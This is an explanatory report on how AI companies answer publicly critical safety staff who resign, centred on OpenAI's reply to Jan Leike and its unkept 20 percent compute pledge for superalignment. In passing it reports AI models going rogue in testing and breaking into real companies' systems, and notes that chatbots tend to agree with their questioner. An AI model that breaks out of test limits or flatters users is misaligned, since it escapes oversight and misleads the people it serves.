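# How AI companies respond when safety staff resign: what their statements promise and leave out

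## What counts as a company's response when safety staff leave?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They employ safety staff to work out how these models could do serious harm and to prevent it. Some study alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities or build safeguards into products. Since 2020, some safety staff have left and publicly criticised their employer in social media posts, open letters or newspaper essays. The company then decides whether to respond, who should respond and how much to promise.

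The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies respond because they fear their own staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. If he is right, a company's reply is meant for its remaining staff as much as for the person who left. The wider audience for these departures varies greatly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, put the views of Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 at 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached roughly 1 million in two days, and Jacob Coxon's, also from Anthropic, passed 100 million within days that September. Lichtenberg counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023. That count excludes Timnit Gebru, who left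 Google in 2020 after a dispute over her work on bias in AI systems, according to Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns*.

| Date | Who left | Role | Stated reason | Form of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Timnit Gebru, Google | Co-led the Ethical AI team | Dispute over her research; she says Google dismissed her | Executive's email to staff, which became public |
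| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Google | Senior AI researcher, on no safety team | To speak freely about AI risk | Executive's statement to the press |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Co-led the Superalignment team | Safety had come second to products | Executives' posts on X |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence | To research and publish more freely | Spokesperson's comment |
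| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Led the Safeguards Research team | Difficulty of letting values govern actions | Company comment on his rank |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Researcher | Advertising in ChatGPT | No comment to at least one outlet that asked |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Trained models | A reckless race to superintelligence | No company statement at first |
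| October 2026 | David Robinson, OpenAI | Led transparency work on the safety team | Too little care between launches | Spokesperson's comment |

OpenAI formed the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI smarter than humans, and closed it in May 2024. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and superintelligence means AI well beyond that.

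### Who counts as safety staff

Loosely defined, a safety departure happens when someone leaves who worked on AI safety or who gives safety as a reason for leaving. The two groups only partly overlap, and Coxon belongs to the second. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as a pretraining researcher. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. It uses a great deal of compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that companies use to train, run and study AI models. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, but he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that only four months of that were at Anthropic. He could describe how people inside talk and what pressures they feel, but he was presumably less well placed to say how a safety team gets its staff and compute.

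Sharma's case is nearly the reverse. He ran a safety research team, and the letter he published when he left makes no definite charge against the company. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. He wrote of pressure to set aside what matters most, but said he saw it in himself and in society at large as well as at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes his remark that he had achieved what he wanted there. It is hard to say what a full answer to such a letter would contain.

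The subject of a complaint can also make it unclear whether a departure counts as a safety departure. Hitzig's essay in *The New York Times* was about OpenAI's plan to sell advertising inside ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a motive to manipulate users. Scripps News counted her among the researchers who build safety guardrails, and CNN (2026) grouped her with Sharma among departing staff who raised alarms, though his concerns included bioweapons. A month later Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robots, left OpenAI over its agreement with the Pentagon. NPR (2026) reported her statement that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. She objected to the company's process, and a spokesperson defended the agreement. The headline of Meyer (2024), *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*,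 describes Brundage as a safety expert, but he left mainly because he wanted more freedom to publish.

Many people leave without criticising anyone. When John Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025, he made no complaint for the company to answer, and Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025) included a warm farewell from its chief science officer. Quiet departures can still greatly reduce a company's safety staff. Fortune (2024) reported that of about 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 remained by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left, thought people were "individually giving up" rather than acting together.

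A former employee's silence is weak evidence that they were content with the company. They may be bound by a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids them to criticise the company, or they may have a financial reason to stay quiet. Employees with vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they have already earned, gain when the company's value rises. Coxon pointed out to Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested, so he had nothing to gain by talking up its valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as hard.

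In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and had not been fired for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this, saying they never received a written explanation and had spent their last months pushing for more cooperation on safety across the industry. If OpenAI's account is right, these are misconduct cases that happen to involve safety staff. But the researchers' account suggests the company may have punished dissent, which would make the dismissals themselves a kind of response. It can also be unclear whether someone resigned or was dismissed. When two co-founders of xAI posted friendly farewells in February 2026, Elon Musk made it sound as though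 he had pushed them out (Tech Brew, 2026).

### Five forms of reply

Companies respond with an executive's post, a spokesperson's comment, an internal memo that becomes public, a change of policy or structure, or silence. The form of the response affects how much readers can rely on the words.

An executive's post comes from someone who controls money, staff and release dates, so a promise in it has some force. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports Leike's complaint that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI's leaders replied on the same platform he had used. A spokesperson's comment usually goes to one news outlet and may reach the public only in a reporter's paraphrase. For example, a spokesperson gave Bloomberg the reply to Robinson, and *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style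 safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarised it in three sentences, which may have left out any qualification in the original wording.

Executives write internal memos for staff, as Google's head of AI did after Gebru's exit, so a memo may contain detail or candour that a press office would cut. But the company can later point out that it never offered the memo to outsiders as a commitment.

A change of policy or structure is the most substantial form of response and the hardest to connect to a departure. OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee to review safety decisions in the same month that Leike resigned. The timing is suggestive at best, because companies have other reasons to reorganise. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post. His post may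 well have prompted them, but they had other events to respond to as well. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development, and to a summer in which AI models under test broke into real companies' systems.

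A report that a company did not respond should give a date and, usually, name who asked. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News about Hitzig, but it may have answered someone else. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "did not immediately respond" about Coxon, which may cover no more than an afternoon. The Next Web stated that Anthropic had issued no corporate response at all. That statement covered the first days after Coxon posted, and a company can respond at any time.

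Posts by current employees fall outside the five forms. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon the day after Coxon resigned. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, began a similar thread by saying that he was posting in a personal capacity. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. None of these statements commits Anthropic to anything. A research lead normally cannot set the company's budget or delay a release on his own authority, and the company can truthfully say afterwards that he spoke for himself. The Next Web made the same distinction when it called Hubinger's figure a personal estimate rather than a company forecast.

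Such posts are still good evidence of what people inside believe, and Hubinger's is unusually good because he runs the work he describes. A colleague's praise, like a colleague's agreement, is not a company statement. Ethan Perez of Anthropic told *The Telegraph* that Sharma's work had been critical to safety there and at other companies, and Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* repeated the remark, which did not address Sharma's worry about values. Anthropic itself commented that Sharma was "not the head of safety nor in charge of broader safeguards", according to the commentary site Future Humanism. That is a company statement, but it concerns his rank and does not address what he wrote.

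### Two tests for a reply

This report uses two tests to compare such different replies. One, the promise test, consists of six questions about each promise: whom it binds, what it commits them to do, how much, by when, who outside the company can check, and what happens if the company doesn't keep it.

| Question | "We will invest more in safety research." | "In 2027 Company X will spend 10 percent of its compute on alignment research; an outside auditor will publish the figure by March 2028, and X will hold back its next model if it falls short." |
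|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | "We": the company, or perhaps one team | Company X |
| To do what? | "Invest" money, staff or compute | Spend compute on alignment research |
| How much? | "More" than some unstated amount | 10 percent |
| By when? | No date | The end of 2027, with the figure out by March 2028 |
| Who outside can check? | Nobody | The auditor, and then any reader |
| What follows if the company misses it? | Nothing | X holds back its next model |

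The longer promise is a checkable commitment, meaning one specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company kept it. Company X could still stretch "alignment research" to cover work that mainly makes its products more agreeable, and the auditor would need a definition of the term to object. The penalty gives the company a reason to keep the promise but doesn't make it checkable.

Most real promises fall between these two. During the dispute over the three dismissals, an OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company already works with outside safety organisations and would announce "ongoing collaborations with several companies imminently". Part of this can be checked, since anyone could see whether an announcement came. But "several" and "imminently" are vague, so the company can decide for itself when it has done enough, and she mentioned no consequence if it never did.

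Outside checks also vary in how much evaluators can see and publish. An embedded evaluator comes from another organisation but works inside the company with access like an employee's. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had agreed to give this access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, but had told its own employees not to share details of model architectures. OpenAI had run a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. An evaluator may therefore know whether a company kept its word but be unable to tell the public.

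To apply the complaint test, a reader lists the critic's objections and marks each one as answered, partly answered or unanswered. A denial, an admission or a remedy counts as an answer if it addresses the objection. A general assurance on the same subject counts as a partial answer.

Robinson complained that OpenAI had failed to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, that it sprints from one launch to the next without enough care, and that AI companies should copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. The spokesperson said OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring of its models, and making sure that models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. This answers the complaint about testing, since it describes a remedy. It partly answers the point about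 nuclear plants, because monitoring and outside testers are extra layers, but the spokesperson said nothing about slow planning. The complaint about launches is also partly answered at best, because limiting capability is not the same as slowing the schedule. OpenAI did shelve the launch of a new model that week after it failed the company's own safety tests, which bears on the schedule more directly than anything the spokesperson said.

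The same comment does badly on the promise test. It binds OpenAI and names some activities, but gives no amounts, dates, or consequences for falling short. The outside testers could perhaps check some of it, if OpenAI let them publish. Most of it is also in the present tense. A company that says it "is tightening" its security is describing work in progress, so there is no point at which it has failed to deliver.

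Neither test measures good faith or results. A company may keep a vague promise well, and it may break a precise one or rewrite it before it is due. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its safety framework, a set of rules for testing and restricting dangerous models. In February 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in that policy. The retreat was easy to see because the commitment was precise, but that precision did not prevent it.

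Another weakness of the complaint test is that it takes the critic's list as given. The critic may be wrong, or may object to something that has not happened. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a race would force it to cut corners later. A company cannot refute a forecast by pointing to its record; it can at most commit to what it will do under that pressure. The size of a critic's audience also should not decide which complaints go on the list. Lichtenberg cites work by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on how a claim gains plausibility by circulating, whether or not it is true, and he concludes that Coxon's reach does not by itself make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

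## What did OpenAI say after Jan Leike resigned, and what did it leave out?

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team together, announced their departures within hours of each other in May 2024. Sutskever praised the company, but Leike criticised it three days later. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied to Leike on X. Their exchange is a good case for the complaint test and the promise test because both sides wrote in their own words and the full texts survive.

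### The week of the resignations

On Monday 13 May OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a new model that could imitate the rhythms of human speech. The next day Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, announced that he was leaving after almost ten years. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". In a message to staff published the same day (OpenAI, 2024), Altman called Sutskever a dear friend and a guiding light of the field, and named Jakub Pachocki the new chief scientist.

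Leike announced his resignation a few hours later, writing only "I resigned." *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that several employees posted their disappointment. One of them, researcher Carroll Wainwright, wrote that nobody had pushed harder than Leike to make AGI safe. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, which published Hetzner's report that Wednesday morning.

Sutskever's friendly farewell is weak evidence about safety at OpenAI. As a board member, he had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and later said he regretted it, so he may have wanted to part on good terms. Departing staff also faced exit contracts that discouraged criticism. In *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), a commentary on the departures, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lukas Gloor, who thought Sutskever had either given in to pressure or was not especially worried.

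Leike worked his last day on Thursday and explained his resignation in a thread of posts on Friday 17 May. Altman replied the same day, according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024). He thanked Leike for his work on alignment research and safety culture and said he was sad to see him go. He agreed that "we have a lot more to do", said the company was committed to doing it, and promised a longer post in the next couple of days.

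Brockman published the longer post on Saturday morning and signed it "Sam and Greg". It was nearly 500 words long, according to Varanasi in *OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman go on the defensive*.

### What Leike objected to

Leike began with thanks, listing his team's research and praising his colleagues. He called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, because people urgently need to learn how to control AI much smarter than themselves. He then made five complaints.

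Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands people who try to make it misbehave), alignment, confidentiality and societal impact. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute over the previous few months, and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety culture and processes over the previous years. He was concerned that the company was not on course to solve these problems.

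Leike ended by demanding that OpenAI become a "safety-first AGI company" and appealing to its employees to change the culture from within. He did not mention Altman, as Mowshowitz noticed.

Leike's complaint about compute is much easier to answer than his complaint about core priorities. OpenAI's leaders could find out how much compute his team had requested and received, so they could confirm or deny a shortage. But Leike did not describe what the leaders wanted to prioritize instead, so readers have to infer it from the rest of the thread. He also gave no figures and named no product that OpenAI had released too soon, so the company would have had to supply most of the details itself to rebut him in detail.

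### What Altman and Brockman wrote

Brockman's post, which *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* copies in full, opens by thanking Leike. Brockman and Altman then say that because Leike's departure had raised questions, they wanted to explain how they thought about OpenAI's "overall strategy".

They then made three numbered points, mostly about past work. First, they wrote, OpenAI had made the world more aware of the risks and opportunities of AGI. It had shown what larger models could do, called for international governance before that was popular, and helped found the science of testing AI for catastrophic risks. Second, it had been laying the foundations for releasing more capable systems safely. They cited GPT-4, saying OpenAI had kept improving the model's behaviour and its monitoring for abuse since the release. Third, they wrote, the future would be harder than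 the past, and safety work would have to rise with the stakes of each new model. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before to make this more systematic.

These claims could all be true even if Leike was right. He was writing about future models and the past few months, while OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. Colin Fraser, whom Mowshowitz lists among people unworried about highly capable AI, granted that OpenAI spends something on preventing abuse and harmful output, but doubted that it had the resources for basic research into more speculative dangers. The work on GPT-4 was of the first kind, and Leike's team did the second. The Preparedness Framework is closer to Leike's concerns because it deals with dangerous abilities in new models. But he ran alignment research at OpenAI when the company adopted the framework, and he still listed preparedness among the areas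 that needed more effort.

Altman and Brockman then said they expected users to deal less with a single chatbot and more with systems that combine several models with tools and act on the user's behalf. They thought OpenAI could deliver such systems safely, but only after an enormous amount of foundational work. One example they gave was thinking carefully about what a system can connect to during training. A model with access to outside tools could presumably do damage before anyone releases it.

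The other example was scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI when its work is too difficult or too plentiful for them to check unaided. One method is to have a second model point out errors in the first model's answers, so that a person only has to judge the criticisms. In his thread, Leike credits his team with the first published work on scalable oversight for large language models. Altman and Brockman were therefore endorsing research that Leike had led, but they did not say who would continue it.

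OpenAI said it did not yet know when it would reach its "safety bar" for releasing such systems, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Of its remarks, this one bears most directly on the charge that products came first. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) interpreted it as a willingness to delay releases over safety concerns. Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* presented it as a rebuttal of the criticism that OpenAI was rushing products to market.

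Both readings are fair, but they make the statement sound stronger than it is. Altman and Brockman wrote that delay was acceptable, not that OpenAI would hold back a system that fell below the bar. They did not define the bar, say who decides when a system has reached it, or explain whether it was the same as the limits in the Preparedness Framework. The remark also concerns systems that OpenAI had yet to build, and does not address whether the company had rushed GPT-4o, which it had shown five days earlier.

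OpenAI then made general promises. It said it would need close feedback, rigorous testing, care at every step, world-class security, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". It also said it would keep doing safety research aimed at different timescales and was continuing to work with governments and others.

Altman and Brockman closed by writing that nobody has a proven method for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* interpreted this as a preference for testing safety during product development over trying to anticipate hypothetical future AI. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, similarly saw a much greater emphasis on testing current models than on developing theory for later ones.

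That reading probably goes a little too far. The same post also mentions research on different timescales, and scalable oversight matters most for models that people can no longer check. Leike's team wasn't doing only theory either. In December 2023 it had published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. OpenAI and Leike could both favour experiments and still disagree about how much of the company's effort should go into the next generation.

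As Axios explained, Altman and OpenAI had decided that the best way to make the technology safe was to release it widely, so that people could get used to it and expose its flaws quickly. That view helps explain the closing argument. The approach works well when the flaws are small enough to fix afterwards, but Leike was worried about machines smarter than people, whose first serious failure might be too large to learn from. Altman and Brockman did not discuss that possibility, and the word "alignment" does not appear in their joint post.

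### Which complaints they answered

The table below applies the complaint test to Altman's first reply as well as the joint statement.

| Leike's complaint | Closest words in the two replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with leaders over core priorities | An outline of strategy that puts benefits and risks side by side | Partly answered |
| Too little effort on preparing for the next models | The Preparedness Framework; security, monitoring and scalable oversight | Partly answered |
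| A shortage of compute | None | Unanswered |
| Safety culture losing out to products | Later release dates are "ok" | Partly answered |
| OpenAI not on course to solve these problems | "A lot more to do"; safe systems possible after enormous work | Partly answered |

Altman conceded that there was "a lot more to do," which almost anyone working on AI safety would agree with. He did not concede Leike's last complaint, that OpenAI was not putting in the effort to do that work. He and Brockman later expressed confidence that safe systems were possible, but gave no reasons to think the company was on course to build them.

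In their joint statement, Altman and Brockman disagreed with Leike about priorities without saying so. Leike wanted a company that put safety first, while they wanted safety and capabilities in harmony and wrote that they believed both in delivering the "tremendous upside" and in reducing the serious risks. This reads like a polite refusal. Their answer would have been fuller if they had acknowledged that Leike wanted a different order of priorities and explained why they thought he was wrong.

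They responded best to the second complaint, where they mentioned several of the areas Leike had listed. They called for world-class security, said OpenAI had improved its monitoring of abuse, and pointed to a published preparedness framework. They left out adversarial robustness and confidentiality. They also didn't say whether any of the eight areas would get a larger share of the company's effort, which was the change Leike had asked for.

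### What they promised

The next table applies the promise test. It leaves out the question about consequences because Altman and Brockman attached none to their promises.

| Promise | Who must do what | How much, and by when | Who outside can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer post | Altman must publish it | One post, in the next couple of days | Anyone |
| To do the "lot more" that remains | OpenAI must do further safety work | Not stated | Nobody |
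| To match safety work to each new model | OpenAI must raise its safety work | In line with the "stakes", which have no measure | Nobody, unless OpenAI publishes what it did |
| To accept later releases | OpenAI may delay a system | No length of delay; until the system reaches the safety bar | Nobody, without a definition of the bar |
| Close feedback, testing, care, security and harmony | OpenAI "needs" to have these | "Rigorous" and "world-class"; no date | Perhaps a security auditor, if OpenAI hired one |
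| To keep doing safety research | OpenAI must continue it | Any amount; no date | Readers of its published papers, in part |
| To keep working with governments and others | OpenAI must continue to collaborate | Not stated | The partners, for their own part |

Altman's promise to write a second reply was the only commitment in the two replies that readers could fully check. He kept it within a day, and Brockman posted the reply.

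Two of the other promises, on safety research and collaboration, are to continue what OpenAI was already doing. OpenAI could keep the first with a much smaller programme than Leike's, and the second by continuing whatever meetings it already held. Leike had complained that the existing level of effort was too low, so a commitment to continue does little to address his complaint. The pledge to keep raising safety work with each new model does imply an increase, but OpenAI would judge both the stakes and how much work they required.

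The wording about testing and security is looser still. Altman and Brockman wrote that "we need to have" these things, which leaves open whether OpenAI already has them. Someone who later found the company's security poor could say it had failed to meet that need, but would struggle to identify a broken promise.

### What they left out

The joint statement contains nothing about compute, although OpenAI had pledged in 2023 to give the Superalignment effort 20 percent of the compute it then held. This is the most damaging omission, because Leike's complaint was specific and the company had the records. Five people familiar with the team's work, speaking anonymously to Kahn, supported Leike's account. Kahn's report appeared three days after the statement, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

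In their joint statement, Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had adopted a safety framework, but they also left out that it had just closed its Superalignment safety team. OpenAI had already confirmed the closure on Friday, according to 10News' *Former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat to shiny products'*, and had said that the team's members would join its other research efforts.

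The joint statement gives no information about staffing. Mowshowitz listed seven safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the previous six months, including Leike, Sutskever and two whom the company had dismissed over alleged leaks. The statement names none of them except Leike, contains no plan to replace them, and does not name a new head of alignment research.

Altman's promise of a longer post is the only part of either reply that includes a date, and neither reply provides for outside checks. Collaboration with governments and "many stakeholders" could mean anything from attending conferences to letting an independent group test a model before release and publish what it finds.

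The joint statement also doesn't mention the exit contracts that tied departing employees' equity to their silence, which Altman addressed in a separate post the same day. Leike had not raised the contracts in his thread, so the omission doesn't count against the reply under the complaint test, but it matters to readers who wanted to know why other former employees had said so little.

### How readers judged the statement

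Critics most often called the statement vague. *Major controversy erupts at OpenAI* (2024), posted on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World the day of the statement, described the two executives as doing damage control and noted that they gave few specifics about how OpenAI prioritises safety. Neowin found the statement "a bit long-winded and vague". *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, an online log of that week's events, commented that it "doesn't really say anything".

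The blogger Michael Tsai (2024) objected instead that Altman and Brockman's words seemed rather hollow and did not match what the company had done. He noted that many people replying on X felt the same way. His objection concerns whether readers could believe Altman and Brockman, so it would stand even if they had been precise.

Mowshowitz had praised Altman's first reply as about the most graceful thing Altman could have said, provided he followed through, and thought a few days was a reasonable time to prepare a proper response. The joint statement disappointed him. He saw no new information in it and no response to Leike's concerns, and he compared it to a scene in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* in which analysts study a diplomat's assurances and find that he said nothing of substance.

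Mowshowitz also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which parts of the statement were new, showed it earlier material from the company, and asked again about each item it had named. By the end, nothing was left on the list. This isn't strong evidence, since chatbots often go along with the person questioning them, and Mowshowitz warned elsewhere in the commentary against taking such output too seriously. Novelty is also a slightly unfair standard, because an old commitment can answer a new complaint if it is specific enough. Most of the commitments in this statement were not specific enough to do that.

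The writer Timothy Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, did not worry about extinction from AI and did not much mind losing the Superalignment team. But he still wanted Altman to say whether he had decided that AI was not dangerous after all, whether he thought the team had taken the wrong approach or been badly managed, and whether its resources would go into a new effort. The joint statement answers only the first question, since it refers to serious risks. Lee's questions are useful because they don't depend on agreeing with Leike, and an honest answer to any of them might have favoured the company.

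Without such an answer, outsiders supplied their own explanations. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024), a law professor, did not discuss the statement but tried to explain the departures. He reasoned that people who believed AI was deadly serious would give up jobs at the leading company only if it had abandoned its support for safety work. He rejected the possibility that the team had become unnecessary, because Leike and Sutskever could then easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. Even if people inside OpenAI honestly disagreed about the danger, he argued, it was irresponsible to close such a team ten months after describing its subject as a threat to humanity.

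His argument is hasty, because researchers may leave after losing a struggle over resources or trust while the company continues safety work that they consider inadequate. Axios's interpretation was kinder to the leadership. It said the departures might point to a larger divide within OpenAI, but were at least as likely to be the last of the dissent over the strategy of speed. In that case, Altman and Brockman had already won the argument inside the company and had little reason to offer concessions. Their statement fits both interpretations, which is a fair criticism of it because it was meant to explain their strategy.

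### The case for the statement

Altman and Brockman set out to explain their strategy, and they partly did. They never claimed to answer Leike point by point, so checking their response against a table of his complaints applies a standard they did not choose. A line-by-line rebuttal might also have looked petty. They treated Leike with respect and did not question his motives or competence. They also made a small concession by leaving everything he had said undisputed on a platform where millions could read it.

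The post does say that the two executives expected AI systems to act on people's behalf, considered scalable oversight a hard unsolved problem, and accepted that safety might delay releases. Because both executives put their names to it, employees could quote the statement about delays when arguing over a launch date. That statement might have been valuable inside the company even though outsiders could not check it.

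This defence is weaker given the statement's purpose, which Altman and Brockman said was to respond to the questions raised by Leike's departure. How an AI company divides computing power between safety and products is part of its strategy, so they could have explained their view of it without discussing Leike.

A better excuse for the omissions is that OpenAI had little time. The statement appeared within a day of the thread, and no company could responsibly work out a new research budget or negotiate access for outside testers that quickly. OpenAI took a further step about ten days later by announcing the Safety and Security Committee (Fortune, 2024). But Altman had given himself a couple of days and did not use them. In a separate post about exit contracts that same Saturday, he identified a specific fault, accepted the blame and offered a remedy. The two executives could also have acknowledged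 closing Leike's team without needing more time, because the company had told reporters about it the day before.

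## What became of OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety?

OpenAI never supplied the details an outsider would need to check its 20 percent pledge, and its leaders later restated the promise in looser terms. The original pledge, which Altman and Brockman left out of their reply to Leike, still looks much more checkable than anything in that reply because it had a number, a purpose and a deadline.

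### The pledge of July 2023

Leike and Sutskever announced OpenAI's Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. They wrote that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence.

The words "to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike described the pledge the same way that month on a podcast, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He spoke of 20 percent of the compute "secured so far" and a goal of solving the problem by mid-2027. On launch day he posted that 20 percent "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

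Many people thought OpenAI had promised more. In August 2023, Wiblin introduced an 80,000 Hours interview with Leike by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources. The *South China Morning Post* reported the pledge without the words "to date", so a reader could take it to cover all the computing power OpenAI would secure over the next four years. OpenAI was buying chips quickly, so that would be a far larger promise.

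Leike and Sutskever also defined what the compute was for. They called the new team OpenAI's chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to help align superintelligence. They treated misuse, disinformation, bias and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Both points mattered a year later, when OpenAI explained how it understood its promise.

### Why outsiders could not check it

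OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured by July 2023, and it did not define "secured", which could mean chips already running or chips under contract for later delivery. Even someone who knew exactly how many chips the Superalignment team used could not have worked out what percentage of the total that was.

OpenAI also set no yearly schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth.

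How much computing power a safety team has each year depends heavily on the schedule. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity in 2023 and doubles it every year. If it gives the safety team a fifth of its 2023 chips to keep, the team has 20 units every year, while the company's total grows to 800 by 2026. But if it promises only a fifth of the work those chips can do in one year, spread evenly over four years, the team gets 5 units a year. The company could also delay most of that smaller amount, giving 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last.

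| What the safety team gets | Share of all capacity in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 units |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.625% | 20 units |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.125% | 20 units |
| A fifth of all capacity, including new chips | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 units |

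The bottom row shows the promise many people thought they had heard, which would give the team fifteen times as much computing power as either of the two rows above it. The top row shows the most generous schedule that fits OpenAI's words, yet even there the team's share falls to 2.5 percent by the last year. A small share in 2026 would therefore not prove that the company had broken its promise. If capacity grew faster than in this example, the shares in the first three rows would fall faster too.

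OpenAI also did not name an auditor, promise to publish its spending or say what would happen if it fell short. On the promise test, the pledge does well on whom it binds, what they must do and by when. It does only moderately well on how much, because it promised 20 percent of a figure that OpenAI had not published. It fails on outside checks and consequences.

### What the team received

Most of what outsiders know about the team's compute comes from people who worked on or close to the team. Kahn spoke to about six of them for his report of 21 May 2024. They said the team got its compute through OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that the team's total never came close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

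Between budget meetings, researchers at OpenAI could request "flex" compute, or extra access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. One source said the shortage had prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish some research.

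The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the sources said this cost the team the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise until a power struggle interfered, whereas the other source's account suggests that the company never budgeted for it.

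In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". If so, and if the percentage is a share of chips, it overstates how much computing the team could do.

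The article also reports that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said this, it supports Kahn's dissenting source.

OpenAI disputed the researchers' belief that it was reserving better hardware for work that made money. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the company does not deny the 1 to 2 percent figure.

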